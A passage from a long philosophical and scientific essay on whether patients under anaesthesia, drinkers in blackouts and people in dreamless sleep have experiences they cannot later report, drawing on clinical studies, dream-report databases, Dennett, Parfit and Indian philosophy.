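There is also no clear case of a person who can take in an unfamiliar instruction, follow it for minutes and use it to answer questions, all without any experience, as the objection supposes. Patients with blindsight are conscious of much else. Such a person would be hard to identify, so this argument is not decisive. Reports from people who recover would be more direct evidence, but researchers have gathered few of them. In one, the patient in the Bardin study said that she had been trying.

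A patient who follows commands very probably has experience, but it is usually less certain that she is following them. There is little doubt when a patient answers several questions correctly. There is much more when the only evidence is a single EEG that differs from one taken at rest, because the difference may not come from imagining the requested movement. When Gorenshtein and colleagues compared stroke patients' recordings while they imagined moving the left hand and the right, the corrected analysis could distinguish the two in only about 4% of patients. The earlier comparison with rest may therefore detect that a patient is making some effort without showing what she is doing.

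Command-following also reveals little about what the patient's experience is like. It doesn't show whether she is in pain, frightened or bored, or how much of the day she is conscious. The man who could answer yes or no might have been able to tell researchers these things if someone had asked him.

### Experience without understanding or will

A negative result, even from a perfect test, would show only that the patient did not follow the command. A six-month-old baby or a dog would fail. An adult may fail because a stroke has destroyed her ability to understand language, though she still hears a voice and finds it soothing. Another may understand the request but be unable to begin the task, as the girl with the tumour may have been. In the study by Bodien and colleagues, 69 of the 101 patients who were minimally conscious minus tested negative, and their doctors did not conclude that they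 were no longer conscious.

Panksepp and colleagues go further, arguing that the deeper parts of the brain can produce raw feelings, such as pain, fear and thirst, without any thought about them. Vegetative patients have often lost much of their cortex, or its connections, but the regions that control thirst usually survive. Panksepp's group applies this to Terri Schiavo, an American woman who died of dehydration after doctors withdrew her artificial feeding under a court decision. They think she might have felt intense thirst despite having no apparent awareness of her surroundings.

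The main evidence Panksepp and colleagues offer comes from animals that lost the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, soon after birth, and from children born without one. Both show what look like emotions. Panksepp and colleagues acknowledge that their view is controversial. A brain that develops without a cortex may organise itself differently from an adult brain that loses one, and someone who thinks that feeling requires a cortex will see the children's smiles and cries as reflexes. Asking patients to imagine playing tennis cannot settle this dispute, because the feelings that Panksepp and colleagues have in mind would not enable anyone to follow an instruction.

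## What memory does to a report of no experience

When nobody can tell from a person's behaviour whether she is conscious, the natural thing to do is ask her once she can speak. This worked for Scott Smith because he remembered the curare experiment. Someone who says she remembers nothing may have had no experience, or she may have had one that something later kept her from reporting.

### From an experience to an answer

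Suppose a woman under sedation dreams that she has missed a train, and half an hour later a researcher asks whether she experienced anything. She will mention the train only if all of the following happen.

1. Encoding: her brain makes a record of the dream that lasts longer than the few minutes for which people can hold something in mind.
2. Storage: the record survives until the researcher asks.
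3. Retrieval: the question brings the record to mind.
4. Judgement: she takes what comes to mind to be a memory of the dream, not something she has just imagined, and thinks it definite enough to mention.
5. Words: she understands the question, can describe the dream and is willing to.

Heavy drinking mostly interferes with encoding. In the review *What Happened?*, White (2003) explains that drunk people can usually repeat something they have just heard, and can often keep it in mind for a few minutes if nothing distracts them, but much of it never reaches long-term memory. Memory can also fail after encoding. Nilsen and colleagues note that dreams under propofol fade quickly, so a patient might describe one on waking but not an hour later.

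Drinkers who have lost only part of an evening often recover some of it when a friend reminds them, which means that they had a record but could not retrieve it. *Alcohol-Induced Blackout* (Lee, Roh and Kim, 2009) reports evidence that retrieval failures cause some memory loss after drinking. But when researchers got people drunk a second time, their lost memories did not return, despite stories of people who hide money while drunk and can find it only when they are drunk again.

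A person may also remember something and still answer "nothing". Some of the sedated men in the study by Valli and colleagues may have done this when asked about dreams. Other people may dismiss an impression as too vague to count. A patient with damage to the language areas of her brain may remember a dream clearly but be unable to tell anyone about it.

How well people usually remember dreams seems to affect what they report after anaesthesia. Nilsen and colleagues cite a study in which only people who often recalled dreams at home reported dreaming under ketamine, and another with a similar result for propofol. The simplest explanation is that some of the others dreamed and forgot. But people who recall many dreams may also have more of them, or be more willing to describe one when asked.

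### Remembering nothing and experiencing nothing

If any of these steps fails, the woman may truthfully say "I remember nothing". She is describing her present state, which nobody is better placed to report. But if she says "I was experiencing nothing", she is making a claim about half an hour ago, which she can only infer from her lack of memories.

A person who reports having had no experience could not have observed its absence at the time, because noticing something is itself an experience. This is easy to overlook because people do experience the absence of other things. They hear the silence when a refrigerator stops humming and see the darkness of a room at night, but a person with no experience at all would experience neither silence nor darkness.

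The woman may add that no time seemed to pass, or that she was gone and then suddenly back. She is describing how waking up felt, though it may seem to her like a memory of being unconscious. People can have the same feeling when they have been awake all along.

The best-known example is Clive Wearing, who lost the ability to form lasting memories after a herpes infection damaged his brain. Servais, Gérard and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients*, recall that he wrote over and over in his diary that he was now awake, sometimes adding that it was the first time in months or years. He often believed, from one minute to the next, that he had just come round. He was right that he was awake, but he had also been awake when he wrote the previous entry, so he was wrong that he had only just woken.

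Servais and colleagues describe three new patients with similar experiences. In all three, an autoimmune disease had inflamed both hippocampi, the brain regions that people need to form new memories of events. One man suddenly realised that he was in the room and had no sense of having been there before. Another had the impression of waking "from a three-minute nap", and a woman felt that she had not lived for a while. They had not been asleep, and they could describe what they were experiencing. The team concluded that the patients had lost the continuity of experience from one moment to the next, but not consciousness itself.

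Forgetting alone does not seem to produce this feeling. People with Alzheimer's disease do not usually report it, nor do people with Korsakoff syndrome, a severe amnesia associated with a lack of vitamin B1. The patient H.M., who could not form new memories after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, did describe his state as "like waking from a dream", but this may have been a stock phrase. Still, Wearing had the feeling after periods when he had been awake and writing, so a patient who has it after an anaesthetic may also have been conscious.

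### How much a report of nothing is worth

A report of no experience is still evidence, and an example with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose 1,000 people have been unresponsive for an hour, and an observer has no idea whether any one of them was having experiences. She therefore treats the two possibilities as equally likely and expects that 500 people had experiences and 500 did not. Of those who had an experience, 40% later report none because one of the five steps failed. Of those who had no experience, 95% report none, and the other 5% describe an experience they never had.

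Now suppose everyone has also taken a drug that impairs memory, so that 90% of those who had an experience report none. Nothing else changes.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Had an experience but report none | 200 | 450 |
| Had no experience and report none | 475 | 475 |
| Everyone who reports none | 675 | 925 |
| Share of these who had an experience | 30% | 49% |

Without the drug, a report of no experience lowers the chance that the person had one from 50% to about 30%. With the drug, the chance falls only to about 49%. The report is informative only to the extent that people who had no experience give it more often than people who had one.

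Five hundred people had experiences in both cases, and the drug only made more of them forget. A researcher who believed every report would wrongly conclude that the drug had prevented experience in 250 more people.

Nobody knows what number to use instead of 40%. Researchers can measure forgetting in sedated patients who can still talk by showing them a picture, having them name it, and asking about it an hour later. An unresponsive patient cannot confirm that she saw the picture, so researchers have to estimate her chance of forgetting from people who could respond, often at lower doses. Because larger doses usually impair memory more, the estimate is probably too low.

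### People who talk and later remember nothing

People who have drunk too much, taken a sedative or had certain seizures sometimes answer questions and later remember nothing about it. Their answers and their later lack of memory are conflicting evidence about whether they were conscious at the time.

In an alcohol blackout, a person stays awake and active but forms few or no lasting memories. White describes an experiment in which ten men, most of them alcoholics, drank about half a litre of bourbon in four hours. An experimenter showed them children's toys and scenes from erotic films, then asked the men about them two minutes, thirty minutes and a day later. After two minutes, most of the men seemed to remember what they had seen. But after thirty minutes, and again the next day, half of them didn't remember the toys or films, or even being shown anything.

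A man who could describe a toy two minutes after seeing it had very probably experienced seeing it, even though he later denied it. As in the isolated forearm studies, others who had behaved in the same way later remembered the experience. This is evidence against the suggestion that the men who forgot had been functioning without experience, like sleepwalkers.

*Reduced central alpha power at rest*, a study of blackouts and sleepwalking, defines a blackout as a period in which a person "maintains consciousness and motor control" but has amnesia. This definition assumes that drinkers are conscious during a blackout, so it is not evidence that they are. Their behaviour is better evidence. *The Burden of Alcohol Use*, a review of drinking among college students, says that others can find it difficult or impossible to tell that a drinker is having a blackout. If so, drinkers in a blackout behave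 much like other drunk people, who can later say what the evening was like.

Blackouts are common. When White and others surveyed 772 undergraduates, 51% of those who had ever drunk alcohol said they had at some time woken up unable to remember things they had done or places they had been. Some learned later that they had driven a car or had sex. The true figure may be higher, since people often find out that memories are missing only when somebody reminds them. In an older study of 100 alcoholics in hospital, 36 said they had never had a blackout, but some may have had one without knowing it.

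Midazolam, a sedative related to Valium, has a similar effect on memory, which is partly why doctors often use it for unpleasant procedures. In *Amnesia after Midazolam and Ketamine Sedation in Children*, 35 children received midazolam, some with ketamine, for procedures that lasted 25 minutes on average. None was deeply sedated, but 29 (83%) did not remember the procedure. Forgetting was more common among children whose behaviour the researchers had rated as negative, though the groups were too small for a statistical test. A child who protests during a procedure probably dislikes it, even if he cannot remember it two hours later.

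It is hard to evaluate a drug that both calms people and makes them forget by asking them afterwards about pain. *A study of patient‐reported pain during bone marrow aspiration and biopsy* found that patients reported pain in all the procedures done under local anaesthetic alone, compared with 29.1% of those in which they also received midazolam. The doctors gave midazolam to everyone who could safely take it, so the two groups also differed in health. Even if the groups had been perfectly matched, a lower rating after the procedure could mean that a patient had felt less pain or that she had forgotten it. Asking patients during the procedure would help to distinguish these possibilities.

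The same problem arises in diagnosing epilepsy. In 1986, the neurologist Pierre Gloor questioned whether doctors could reliably judge consciousness during a seizure. He divided consciousness into several abilities, including perceiving and attending to things, relating them to one's own memories, remembering recent events, and reacting voluntarily. If a seizure disrupts only the memory of recent events, a patient may talk sensibly throughout it and afterwards say that she was unconscious.

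Under the current international rules, set out in *Updated classification of epileptic seizures* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025), doctors judge consciousness by whether the patient responds during the seizure and whether she remembers it later. If she fails either test, they classify the seizure as one with impaired consciousness. This gives clinics around the world a common procedure, but a seizure can be classified this way only because the patient forgot it. Beniczky and colleagues recognise this problem and tell doctors to consider whether a patient who recalls nothing had a seizure that affected only her memory, and whether one who did not respond had lost the ability to move or to understand speech.

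*A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025* describes the opposite case, in which a patient punched, kicked and screamed for less than a minute and could not answer when people called to him. He remembered the seizure afterwards and had responded to nonverbal cues during it. The guide concludes that the seizure had disrupted his language and movements but not his consciousness. If he had forgotten it, his doctors would have had much less reason to think he had been conscious.

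### Pain that patients do not recall the next day

Many operations begin with an injection of propofol, which often burns for a few seconds before the patient stops responding. *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain* (Bellouni, Clanet and colleagues, 2026) reports how many patients remember this. At a hospital in Brussels, anaesthetists noted whether each patient grimaced, complained, pulled her hand away or otherwise reacted. Interviewers who had not seen these notes telephoned the patients the next day. Of the 1,043 patients they reached, 102 (9.8%) remembered pain from the injection, and half of these rated it 7 out of 10 or higher.

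The anaesthetists had seen a reaction in 69 of the 102 patients who remembered pain (68%) and in 607 of the 941 who did not (65%). Of the patients who reacted, 10% remembered pain, compared with 9% of those who showed no reaction. A patient's behaviour was therefore almost no help in predicting whether she would remember pain.

Bellouni and colleagues consider whether the reactions were reflexes, which need not involve pain. They also consider whether patients lost consciousness before their brains had recorded the event. Reflexes could explain why a hand pulled away, but they don't explain complaints well. The anaesthetists recorded a spoken complaint from 130 patients, 116 of whom (89%) remembered no pain the next day. Patients are awake when the injection starts, and someone who complains aloud that it hurts is reporting the pain as it happens. So most of these 116 probably felt pain and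 forgot it.

It is less clear why reactions did not predict memory at all. If patients in greater pain both reacted more and remembered more, reactions and memory should be correlated. Perhaps grimaces and withdrawn hands are poor signs of how much the injection hurt, or memory may depend mainly on how long a patient stays conscious after the burning begins. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need patients to rate the pain while the drug was going in. Either way, many more patients very likely felt pain than the 9.8% who remembered it.

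### A paralysing drug and an amnesic instead of an anaesthetic

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978), reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1981), discusses surgical patients who received curare instead of an anaesthetic in the 1940s. They lay still, and the only sign that the operations had hurt was their complaint afterwards that they had felt every cut. Their doctors did not believe them, perhaps because most of the patients were infants and small children.

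Dennett imagines doctors combining curare, which paralyses the patient, with a second drug that has no effect on experience or memory during the operation but erases all memory of it some hours later. The patient would feel everything during the operation but later have no memory of it to report. Dennett asks how we know that the anaesthetics in actual use are not like this mixture.

The problem he described was partly real, since anaesthetists use muscle relaxants and several of their drugs impair memory. A prominent anaesthetist told him that when a patient might have been awake during surgery, "we give scopolamine to get us off the hook", though it did not always work. Scopolamine was also part of "twilight sleep", a drug combination that doctors once recommended for childbirth. One pharmacology textbook discussing it used the phrase "obstetrical amnesia or analgesia", as if forgetting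 pain and not feeling it were much the same.

Dennett thinks the usual reassurance, that anaesthetics make people unconscious and unconscious people feel no pain, assumes what it needs to prove. If doctors judge patients unconscious because they do not wake up when disturbed and remember nothing later, they would also judge a patient who had received the mixture to be unconscious.

Dennett's own answer relies on what the drugs do in the brain. General anaesthetics suppress the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem that keeps the cortex aroused. Signals from the surgeon's knife still reach the cortex, but they die out instead of spreading, so the brain does not finish analysing them. He argues that pain normally requires this analysis. Curare has no such effect, and by stipulation neither does the second drug, so someone who studied the patient's brain could tell the mixture from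 an anaesthetic.

Dennett's sketch dates from the 1970s and does not apply to every drug, since he notes that ketamine does not suppress the reticular formation. It also depends on his claim about what pain requires. But he was right to look for evidence other than behaviour and memory, because the mixture removes both. He also points out that the patient's state could in principle be detected, since electrodes on the nerves that control her muscles could let her send signals. The isolated forearm technique gives patients a simpler way to signal, and some squeeze a hand but later remember nothing.

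The thought experiment shows that someone could lie still, remember nothing and have been in agony, but not that this is common. Very fast forgetting could also prevent pain. Dennett discusses a suggestion by Brazier that anaesthetics may make people forget each moment as it passes, so that the brain never gets as far as recognising a pain. A drug that erases memories after the operation, by contrast, comes too late to change what the patient felt.

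Dennett says that most of us would refuse the mixture even if it were cheaper and safer than a real anaesthetic. He met some people who said they would accept it, and he thought logical behaviourism had misled them. But someone could believe that the operation would hurt and still not care, because she would never know about it afterwards.

### Whether forgotten pain matters

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines an operation that patients have to undergo without an anaesthetic because they must cooperate with the surgeon. It is so painful that the hospital afterwards gives them a drug to make them forget it. Parfit wakes up in this hospital and cannot remember whether he has had his operation. A nurse tells him that he is either a patient who suffered for ten hours yesterday or one who will suffer for one hour later today. He would be greatly relieved to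 learn that he had already suffered the ten hours.

Parfit thinks he is relieved because people care less about their pain once it is over, whether or not they remember it. In a second version of the story there is no amnesia. He remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long, and he has either had five hours of pain with none to come, or two hours with another hour to come. He would still prefer the five hours, so forgetting does not explain why he prefers the longer operation, and his preference does not show that forgotten pain doesn't matter.

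Most people would be distressed at the thought of an hour of agony during an operation, even if they knew they would forget it. Parfit adds the case of a man who knows he is about to die and then learns that his death will be painful. He will not remember the pain either, but nobody would tell him that he therefore has no reason to mind it. This seems decisive against the view that pain matters only if the person later remembers it.

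Parfit stipulates that his patients feel pain, so his story cannot show whether a real patient did. It does show that a patient's attitude afterwards is poor evidence of whether she felt pain. Someone who shrugs when told about an operation she has forgotten may be relieved that it is over, and she would have the same attitude whether or not it had hurt.

Surgeons sometimes wake patients in the middle of an operation, such as some kinds of brain surgery. *The effect of remimazolam on postoperative memory retention and delayed regeneration* mentions the use of remimazolam, a relative of midazolam, for such operations. The amnesia it causes should help to protect patients from being traumatised by the memory. According to the paper, the amnesia should also reduce the discomfort of waking during surgery. But a patient who later forgets the discomfort still feels it while she is awake, unless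 the drug also calms her at the time.

Bellouni and colleagues suggest that remembering the pain of a propofol injection may matter more to patients than their brief reactions at the time, and they ask whether doctors need to try to prevent the pain in everyone. They have a point, since a bad memory may make someone anxious about her next operation, and the burning lasts only seconds. But a patient about to have the injection has a reason to want it not to hurt, whether or not she will remember the pain. If preventing the pain is easy and safe, the fact that most patients will forget it is a weak reason not to try.

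### When there was nothing to forget

Possible forgetting weakens the evidence against experience but does not provide evidence for it, so these cases do not make it likely that a particular person who remembers nothing had an experience. In the worked example, the drug that impaired memory brought the chance of experience from 30% back up to 49%, just below the observer's starting estimate of 50%. If the observer had started at only 5% because the patient's brain was almost inactive, the chance after a report of no experience from someone who had taken the drug would still be just under 5%.

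Anyone who thinks the patient was conscious therefore needs other evidence, such as a squeeze of the hand, a complaint at the time, or brain activity like that of people who are having experiences. Without such evidence, one could say "she may have forgotten" of every patient who remembers nothing, including those who had no experience.

Reports of experience can be wrong too. Nilsen and colleagues warn that people often confabulate just after waking from sleep or anaesthesia, sincerely describing things that did not happen. A drowsy patient asked about her dreams may put together an answer from whatever is going through her mind in the recovery room.

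A drug that causes forgetting also makes positive reports less reliable, because it removes many of the true ones and leaves the false ones. In the same invented example, without the drug, 300 people correctly report an experience and 25 report one they did not have, so 92% of positive reports are correct. With the drug, only 50 people correctly report an experience and the same 25 are mistaken, so the figure falls to 67%.

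Nilsen and colleagues argue that anyone who dismisses reports of dreams under anaesthesia as confabulation has to prove it. This is a sensible guard against the mistake of the doctors who did not believe the children given curare, but it does not tell us how often people report dreams they did not have. A memory is more convincing if it includes something the patient could only have learned during the period in question, such as a remark by the surgeon. Dreams seldom allow this check, because nobody else could have witnessed the events in them, such as the woman missing her train.

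## Whether dreamless sleep is free of experience

Most people remember nothing from most of a night's sleep, and the usual explanation is that they experienced nothing for much of it. In 2008 Giulio Tononi used this idea to explain what "consciousness" means, writing that everybody knows what it is because it is "what vanishes every night when we fall into a dreamless sleep". Searle's timetable depends on the same idea. The philosopher Evan Thompson calls it the default view in *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness*, and he thinks the evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

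Part of that evidence comes from people woken from deep sleep, many of whom describe only a scrap of thought or remember nothing. The rest comes from measuring how the brain responds when researchers stimulate a small area of the cortex with an electrical pulse. In a waking person, the pulse produces a changing pattern of waves that spreads to distant regions and lasts about 300 milliseconds. In deep sleep, the first response is stronger, but it stays where it began and dies out after about 150 milliseconds. Many neuroscientists infer that the parts of the brain stop influencing one another in deep sleep, and that consciousness depends on this influence.

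Thompson replies that neuroscientists usually study experiences that people can report. To report an experience, a person has to attend to it and hold it in mind, and this may be what requires distant brain regions to work together. An experience that the sleeper could not access might not require them to. The pulse experiments therefore can't rule out such experiences, though Thompson's reply doesn't show that they exist.

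### Waking people and asking them

Researchers divide sleep into stages by recording brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone. In rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the brain's activity looks much as it does in waking, while most muscles are limp. Non-REM sleep consists of N1, the drowsy stage of falling asleep; N2, which is deeper; and N3, the deepest, which has large, slow brain waves. Researchers have often used "dreamless sleep" to mean N3.

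*We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (Stucky, 2025) describes an early attempt to find out what people experience in non-REM sleep. In 1937 a team twisted a doorknob and woke someone from what is now called N3. The sleeper said that someone "had made a noise like a train". The team attributed the dream to a minute of lighter sleep between the noise and the question. In a large study in the 1950s, after the discovery of REM sleep, people reported dreams after 80% of awakenings from REM sleep but only 7% of those from non-REM sleep. Many people concluded that dreams happen only in REM sleep. The psychologist David Foulkes then asked sleepers what had been going through their minds instead of what they had been dreaming, and they reported experiences after up to 70% of non-REM awakenings.

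*A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) defines three categories for sleepers' answers so that different laboratories can combine their results. An answer counts as an experience if the sleeper recalls some content, and as a white dream if she is convinced that she was experiencing something but can't recall any of it. It counts as "no experience" if she recalls no experience and has no impression of having had one. This last category would also include a sleeper who dreamed and then forgot even that she had dreamed.

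Stucky combined the results of 69 studies published between 2000 and 2024. He did not search for them systematically, so he may have missed some. The table shows the average percentage of awakenings that produced each answer.

| Sleep stage | Recalled experience | White dream | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 85% | 10% | 2% |
| N2 | 53% | 22% | 36% |
| N3 | 51% | 29% | 21% |
| REM | 83% | 7% | 13% |

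The rows do not add up to 100% because all the studies reported how often people recalled an experience, but only 22 counted white dreams separately. For non-REM sleep as a whole, people recalled an experience about 60% of the time on average.

If "dreamless sleep" means N3, people describe an experience after about half of their awakenings from it. The sleep scientist J. Allan Hobson doubted such reports because people who have just left deep sleep are often confused, and their brains may still be producing slow waves while they talk. They may therefore be describing something that the awakening itself set off. This doubt is reasonable, but the same confusion also makes reports of no experience unreliable.

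If slow waves suppress experience, people should report less of it after N3 than after N2. Stucky found no significant difference between the two stages, and the average share of "nothing" answers was lower in N3. Wong, Herzog and their co-workers found that reports of experience become less likely as non-REM sleep deepens, but their trend includes the large drop from N1 to the deeper stages. When Stucky analysed a later version of their database, recall was slightly but not significantly lower in N3 than in N2. Researchers may have missed a small difference because they have woken far fewer people from N3. People are also harder to wake from N3, and failed attempts might leave some "nothing" answers uncounted.

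How researchers wake people seems to affect recall more than which of these two stages they wake them from. In non-REM sleep, recall was about 20 percentage points higher when researchers called the sleeper's name than when they used an alarm. People also recalled more at home than in a laboratory, and less in studies that lasted several days. An alarm sounds after the experience in question, so it cannot have prevented it. Stucky concludes that many people who report nothing have forgotten a dream.

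This is good evidence that forgetting is common, but it has two weaknesses. The 69 studies were not randomly assigned to use alarms or voices, so laboratories that call people by name may differ in other ways. Gentle awakenings may also be slower, which would leave time for a new experience as the person wakes. An experiment that woke the same people both ways, equally fast, would remove most of the doubt.

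People also differ widely in how often they report dreams from non-REM sleep. In a 1959 study, people who remembered dreams on most mornings reported them after 53% of non-REM awakenings, compared with 17% for people who rarely remembered dreams. In the database, the differences between people in non-REM sleep were larger than chance, age, sex or study design could explain. Some people may have fewer experiences in deep sleep, or may be worse at recalling them before they fade.

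### Predicting the answer from brain activity

If some feature of brain activity reliably accompanied experience, researchers would not have to depend on a sleeper's memory. To help find one, Wong, Herzog and their co-workers built the DREAM database, which began with 20 datasets covering 505 people and 2,643 awakenings. In a first analysis, they took the last thirty seconds of EEG before each awakening in six of the datasets and trained a computer program to predict, from three electrodes, whether the sleeper would report an experience or no experience.

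The program did better than chance, but not by much. Given two randomly chosen recordings, one from a sleeper who reported an experience and one from a sleeper who didn't, it would correctly identify which was which about 59% of the time for non-REM sleep and 70% for REM sleep, compared with 50% for guessing. The non-REM figure may overstate how well the program detects experience, because it includes N1, a stage of light sleep from which nearly everyone reports an experience. A program that could only tell light sleep from deep sleep could therefore do better than guessing.

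Even a much better program would learn only to predict reports, because it learns from what people said. If people usually report "nothing" after a certain brain rhythm, they may have had no experience during it, or they may have had one and forgotten it.

The psychologist and philosopher Antti Revonsuo argued that researchers who really understood how the brain produces experience should be able to work out what a sleeper is dreaming from her brain activity alone, and he proposed this as a test for theories of consciousness. Wong, Noreika and colleagues (2020), in *The Dream Catcher experiment*, tried an easier version, judging only whether the sleeper was dreaming. One team woke nine volunteers repeatedly from N2 and N3 sleep and chose 54 one-minute recordings, half from before reports of a dream and half from before reports of dreamless sleep. A second team received the recordings without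 the reports.

The second team made five attempts, with more information each time. At first they had only the 54 recordings. Next they learned which recordings formed pairs, with one of each kind from the same person, and then which pairs came from the same person. For the fourth attempt they saw each person's recordings sorted into two groups of three, and for the fifth they saw all 54 sorted into two groups of 27. They used the strength of brain rhythms, which earlier studies had linked to dreaming, but never did significantly better than chance.

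This result counts against the idea that the strength of these rhythms clearly shows whether a person is dreaming. It does not rule out a weak connection like the one in the larger database, which could easily go undetected in 54 recordings. The experimenters also sorted the recordings by what the volunteers said. If some volunteers had dreamed and forgotten it, the "dreamless" group contained dreams, and even a perfect detector of experience would have appeared to make mistakes.

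### "I slept peacefully and I did not know anything"

Indian philosophers argued about consciousness in deep sleep long before anyone could record brain activity. The Yoga and Advaita Vedānta schools thought that a remark people make in the morning, "I slept peacefully and I did not know anything," showed that consciousness continues in dreamless sleep. The Nyāya school disagreed. The earliest version of the argument that Thompson knows of comes from a third- or fourth-century commentary on the *Yoga Sūtras*. Applied to a man who has just woken up, it goes as follows.

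1. He is aware that he slept peacefully and knew nothing.
2. He is aware of this because he remembers it, without having to work it out.
3. People can remember only what they have experienced.
4. So he experienced the peace, and the not-knowing, while he was asleep.

According to these schools, a person in deep sleep is still aware, but not of any object. The sleeper has no thoughts or images and no sense of being someone who is asleep.

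The Nyāya philosophers rejected the second step. They thought the man infers that he knew nothing. His senses and mind had shut down, and people in that state know nothing, as when someone faints or is hit on the head. He need not go through this reasoning explicitly, but it justifies his remark.

The Advaita philosophers asked how someone who wakes from dreamless sleep knows that his senses had shut down. If his reason is that he knew nothing, he is arguing in a circle, because he inferred that he knew nothing from the shutdown of his senses. He might say instead that his senses feel refreshed. But then he must have learned that senses feel refreshed after inactivity, and he has never observed his own senses inactive, because he is always asleep at the time. If he infers that they were inactive on those earlier occasions too, the same question comes up again.

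Each school also had other reasons for its answer. Advaita philosophers held that the self is consciousness, so consciousness could not lapse while the self existed. Nyāya philosophers held that there is no consciousness without an object. Thompson sets these doctrines aside and asks whether the morning remark could be a memory.

The charge of circularity holds only if the man's evidence is limited to his own case, but he has also watched other people sleep through a storm. He remembers lying down in the dark, sees that it is now light, and remembers nothing in between. He can reasonably infer that he slept and was unaware of his surroundings. He can't infer that he had no experience, because watching a sleeper who doesn't react to a storm does not reveal whether she is dreaming. So the Nyāya account explains how he could know that he "did not know anything" without remembering it, but it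 doesn't show that he was unconscious.

A sleeper who wakes and says he slept "peacefully" may be describing how he feels now rather than remembering his sleep. Thompson acknowledges that people can wake refreshed after a restless night and tired after a sound one. Some people also have a vivid but false impression of having just emerged from a blank, as Clive Wearing did.

Thompson answers that the argument requires only that one of these impressions could be a genuine memory, not that they are reliable. The meaning of "memory" implies that a genuine memory of dreamless sleep would come from an experience during it. But the Nyāya philosophers deny that anyone has such memories, and the mere possibility does not show that they are wrong. The argument does establish that experience in dreamless sleep is a coherent idea, so scientists should not exclude it by definition.

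The philosopher Jennifer Windt, in her commentary on Thompson, *Just in Time* (2015), is also persuaded that experience during dreamless sleep is possible, but notes that researchers would need a way to distinguish genuine memories from false ones. She adds that "I experienced nothing" can mean either that the speaker had an experience without content or that they had no experience at all. Researchers who record both as "nothing" can't tell which was meant.

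Researchers usually ask people they wake, "What was going through your mind?", which leads people to look for thoughts and images. Thompson proposes asking instead what they were feeling just before they woke, and whether their sleep had been clear and peaceful or restless and dull. This might uncover something that the usual question misses, though it might also suggest an answer to someone who has none. One way to check is to compare people who feel equally rested on waking. If their answers are memories of sleep, they should still vary with their brain activity before they woke.

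### Experiences that are not dreams

Some of the disagreement about dreamless sleep is about what to call a dream. Windt, Nielsen and Thompson, in *Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?*, reserve the word for hallucinations in which the sleeper seems to be present in a world, here and now. They then distinguish three types of dreamless experience:

- isolated images, sensations of movement, and thinking, with no scene around them;
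- sensations that come mostly from the sleeper's real body or surroundings, such as a pain or a noise;
- states with no images or thoughts at all, and perhaps no sense of self, if there are any.

The DREAM database, by contrast, counts every experience that a sleeper recalls as a dream. Going over tomorrow's shopping during N2 sleep is a dream by this definition but a dreamless experience by the other. Such thinking is common in non-REM sleep, so if "dreamless" means without an imaginary world, dreamless sleep quite often includes experience. Windt and her co-authors leave open whether some periods of sleep are entirely without experience.

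They apply the same caution to sleepwalkers, whom others have described as acting without any experience. One patient stood up in bed during N3 sleep and raised his arm, and later said he had been trying to hold up a collapsing roof. Other sleepwalkers describe short, unpleasant scenes, and most say they were dreaming of the room they were in. Some episodes may still involve no experience, but an observer can't tell which ones by watching.

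People with insomnia may be another example. When researchers wake them from N2 or REM sleep, they are more likely than good sleepers to say that they were already awake. Windt and her co-authors suggest that some of them were having thoughts or bodily sensations in their sleep and mistook these for wakefulness. If so, they were wrong about being awake but right that they were experiencing something.

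The evidence is thinnest for awareness with no content at all. Alcaraz-Sanchez (2025), in *This strange phenomenon could unlock the secrets of the mind*, writes that some people have this kind of quiet awareness in their sleep, and that contemplative traditions have described it for centuries. Experienced meditators sometimes report "witnessing" their sleep in this way. One team found that long-term Buddhist meditators had more fast (gamma) brain activity during non-REM sleep than people who did not meditate, and that those with more training had more of it. Gamma activity often accompanies conscious thought, but it accompanies other things too. The finding is also a difference between groups of people, so it does not show that gamma activity rose when a meditator was witnessing her sleep.

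Personal accounts are more vivid but hard to interpret. Windt's commentary quotes a 1995 account by Clare Johnson of a lucid dream, one in which she knew she was dreaming. She had no body and seemed to be one of millions of greyish dots. Then she felt herself become all of them, and there was only "a blissful sense of timelessness and oneness" until she began to feel the weight of her body in bed. Windt suggests that a bare sense of time may be all that remains in such states, but calls the account anecdotal evidence at best. It is also unclear whether Johnson is describing awareness without content, since she mentions bliss, expansion and light.

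All such accounts are memories, and many come from people who have practised reaching the state and have heard how it is supposed to feel. Training may make their reports more accurate, or it may only make them more confident. In one study, meditators were more confident than others that they could sense their own heartbeats but were no better at it. The reports are also hard to interpret because people describe a state with no content mostly by what was missing. Someone who experienced nothing while asleep and then woke up feeling calm might use many of the same words.

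### Are dreams experiences at all?

Nobody in these disputes except Norman Malcolm doubts that a person who wakes up and describes a dream was experiencing something while she slept. In the 1950s he argued that a person in any state of consciousness is, by definition, not sound asleep, and that to a sound sleeper "things cannot even seem". He thought it as wrong to conclude that a man who was frightened in a dream had felt fear in his sleep as to conclude that a man who dreamed of climbing a mountain had climbed one in his sleep.

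Windt explains in *Reporting dream experience* (2013) that Malcolm's reason was a theory about meaning. Following Wittgenstein, he held that the criteria people use for applying a word determine its meaning. He thought the only criterion for "dream" was what someone says on waking, so nothing about a sleeping person could show that she is dreaming. When scientists began to treat REM sleep as a sign of dreaming, he objected that they were no longer talking about the same thing.

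Putnam replied, as he had about pain, that people can learn a word from one kind of evidence and later discover other evidence for the same thing. Windt adds that even if "sound asleep" did mean "without experience", this would be a fact about words. A woman who woke from a nightmare would then not have been sound asleep in Malcolm's sense, but whether she was afraid during the night would still be an open question. Malcolm used a definition to settle a question of fact about all sound sleep, as Searle did about dreamless sleep with his timetable. Malcolm also had no explanation for why people who had experienced nothing would wake with the impression that they had.

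In his 1976 article *Are Dreams Experiences?*, Daniel Dennett suggested that the brain might compose a story during REM sleep without any experience, then load it into memory as the person wakes, like a cassette into a player. She would then remember being chased without having experienced it. The amnesic drug in his essay on pain does the reverse, leaving an experience without a memory of it. Dennett did not insist that the cassette theory was true. He argued that remembering a dream can't show whether the theory is false, since the memory would be the same either way, and he thought we would need a good theory of the brain to settle the question.

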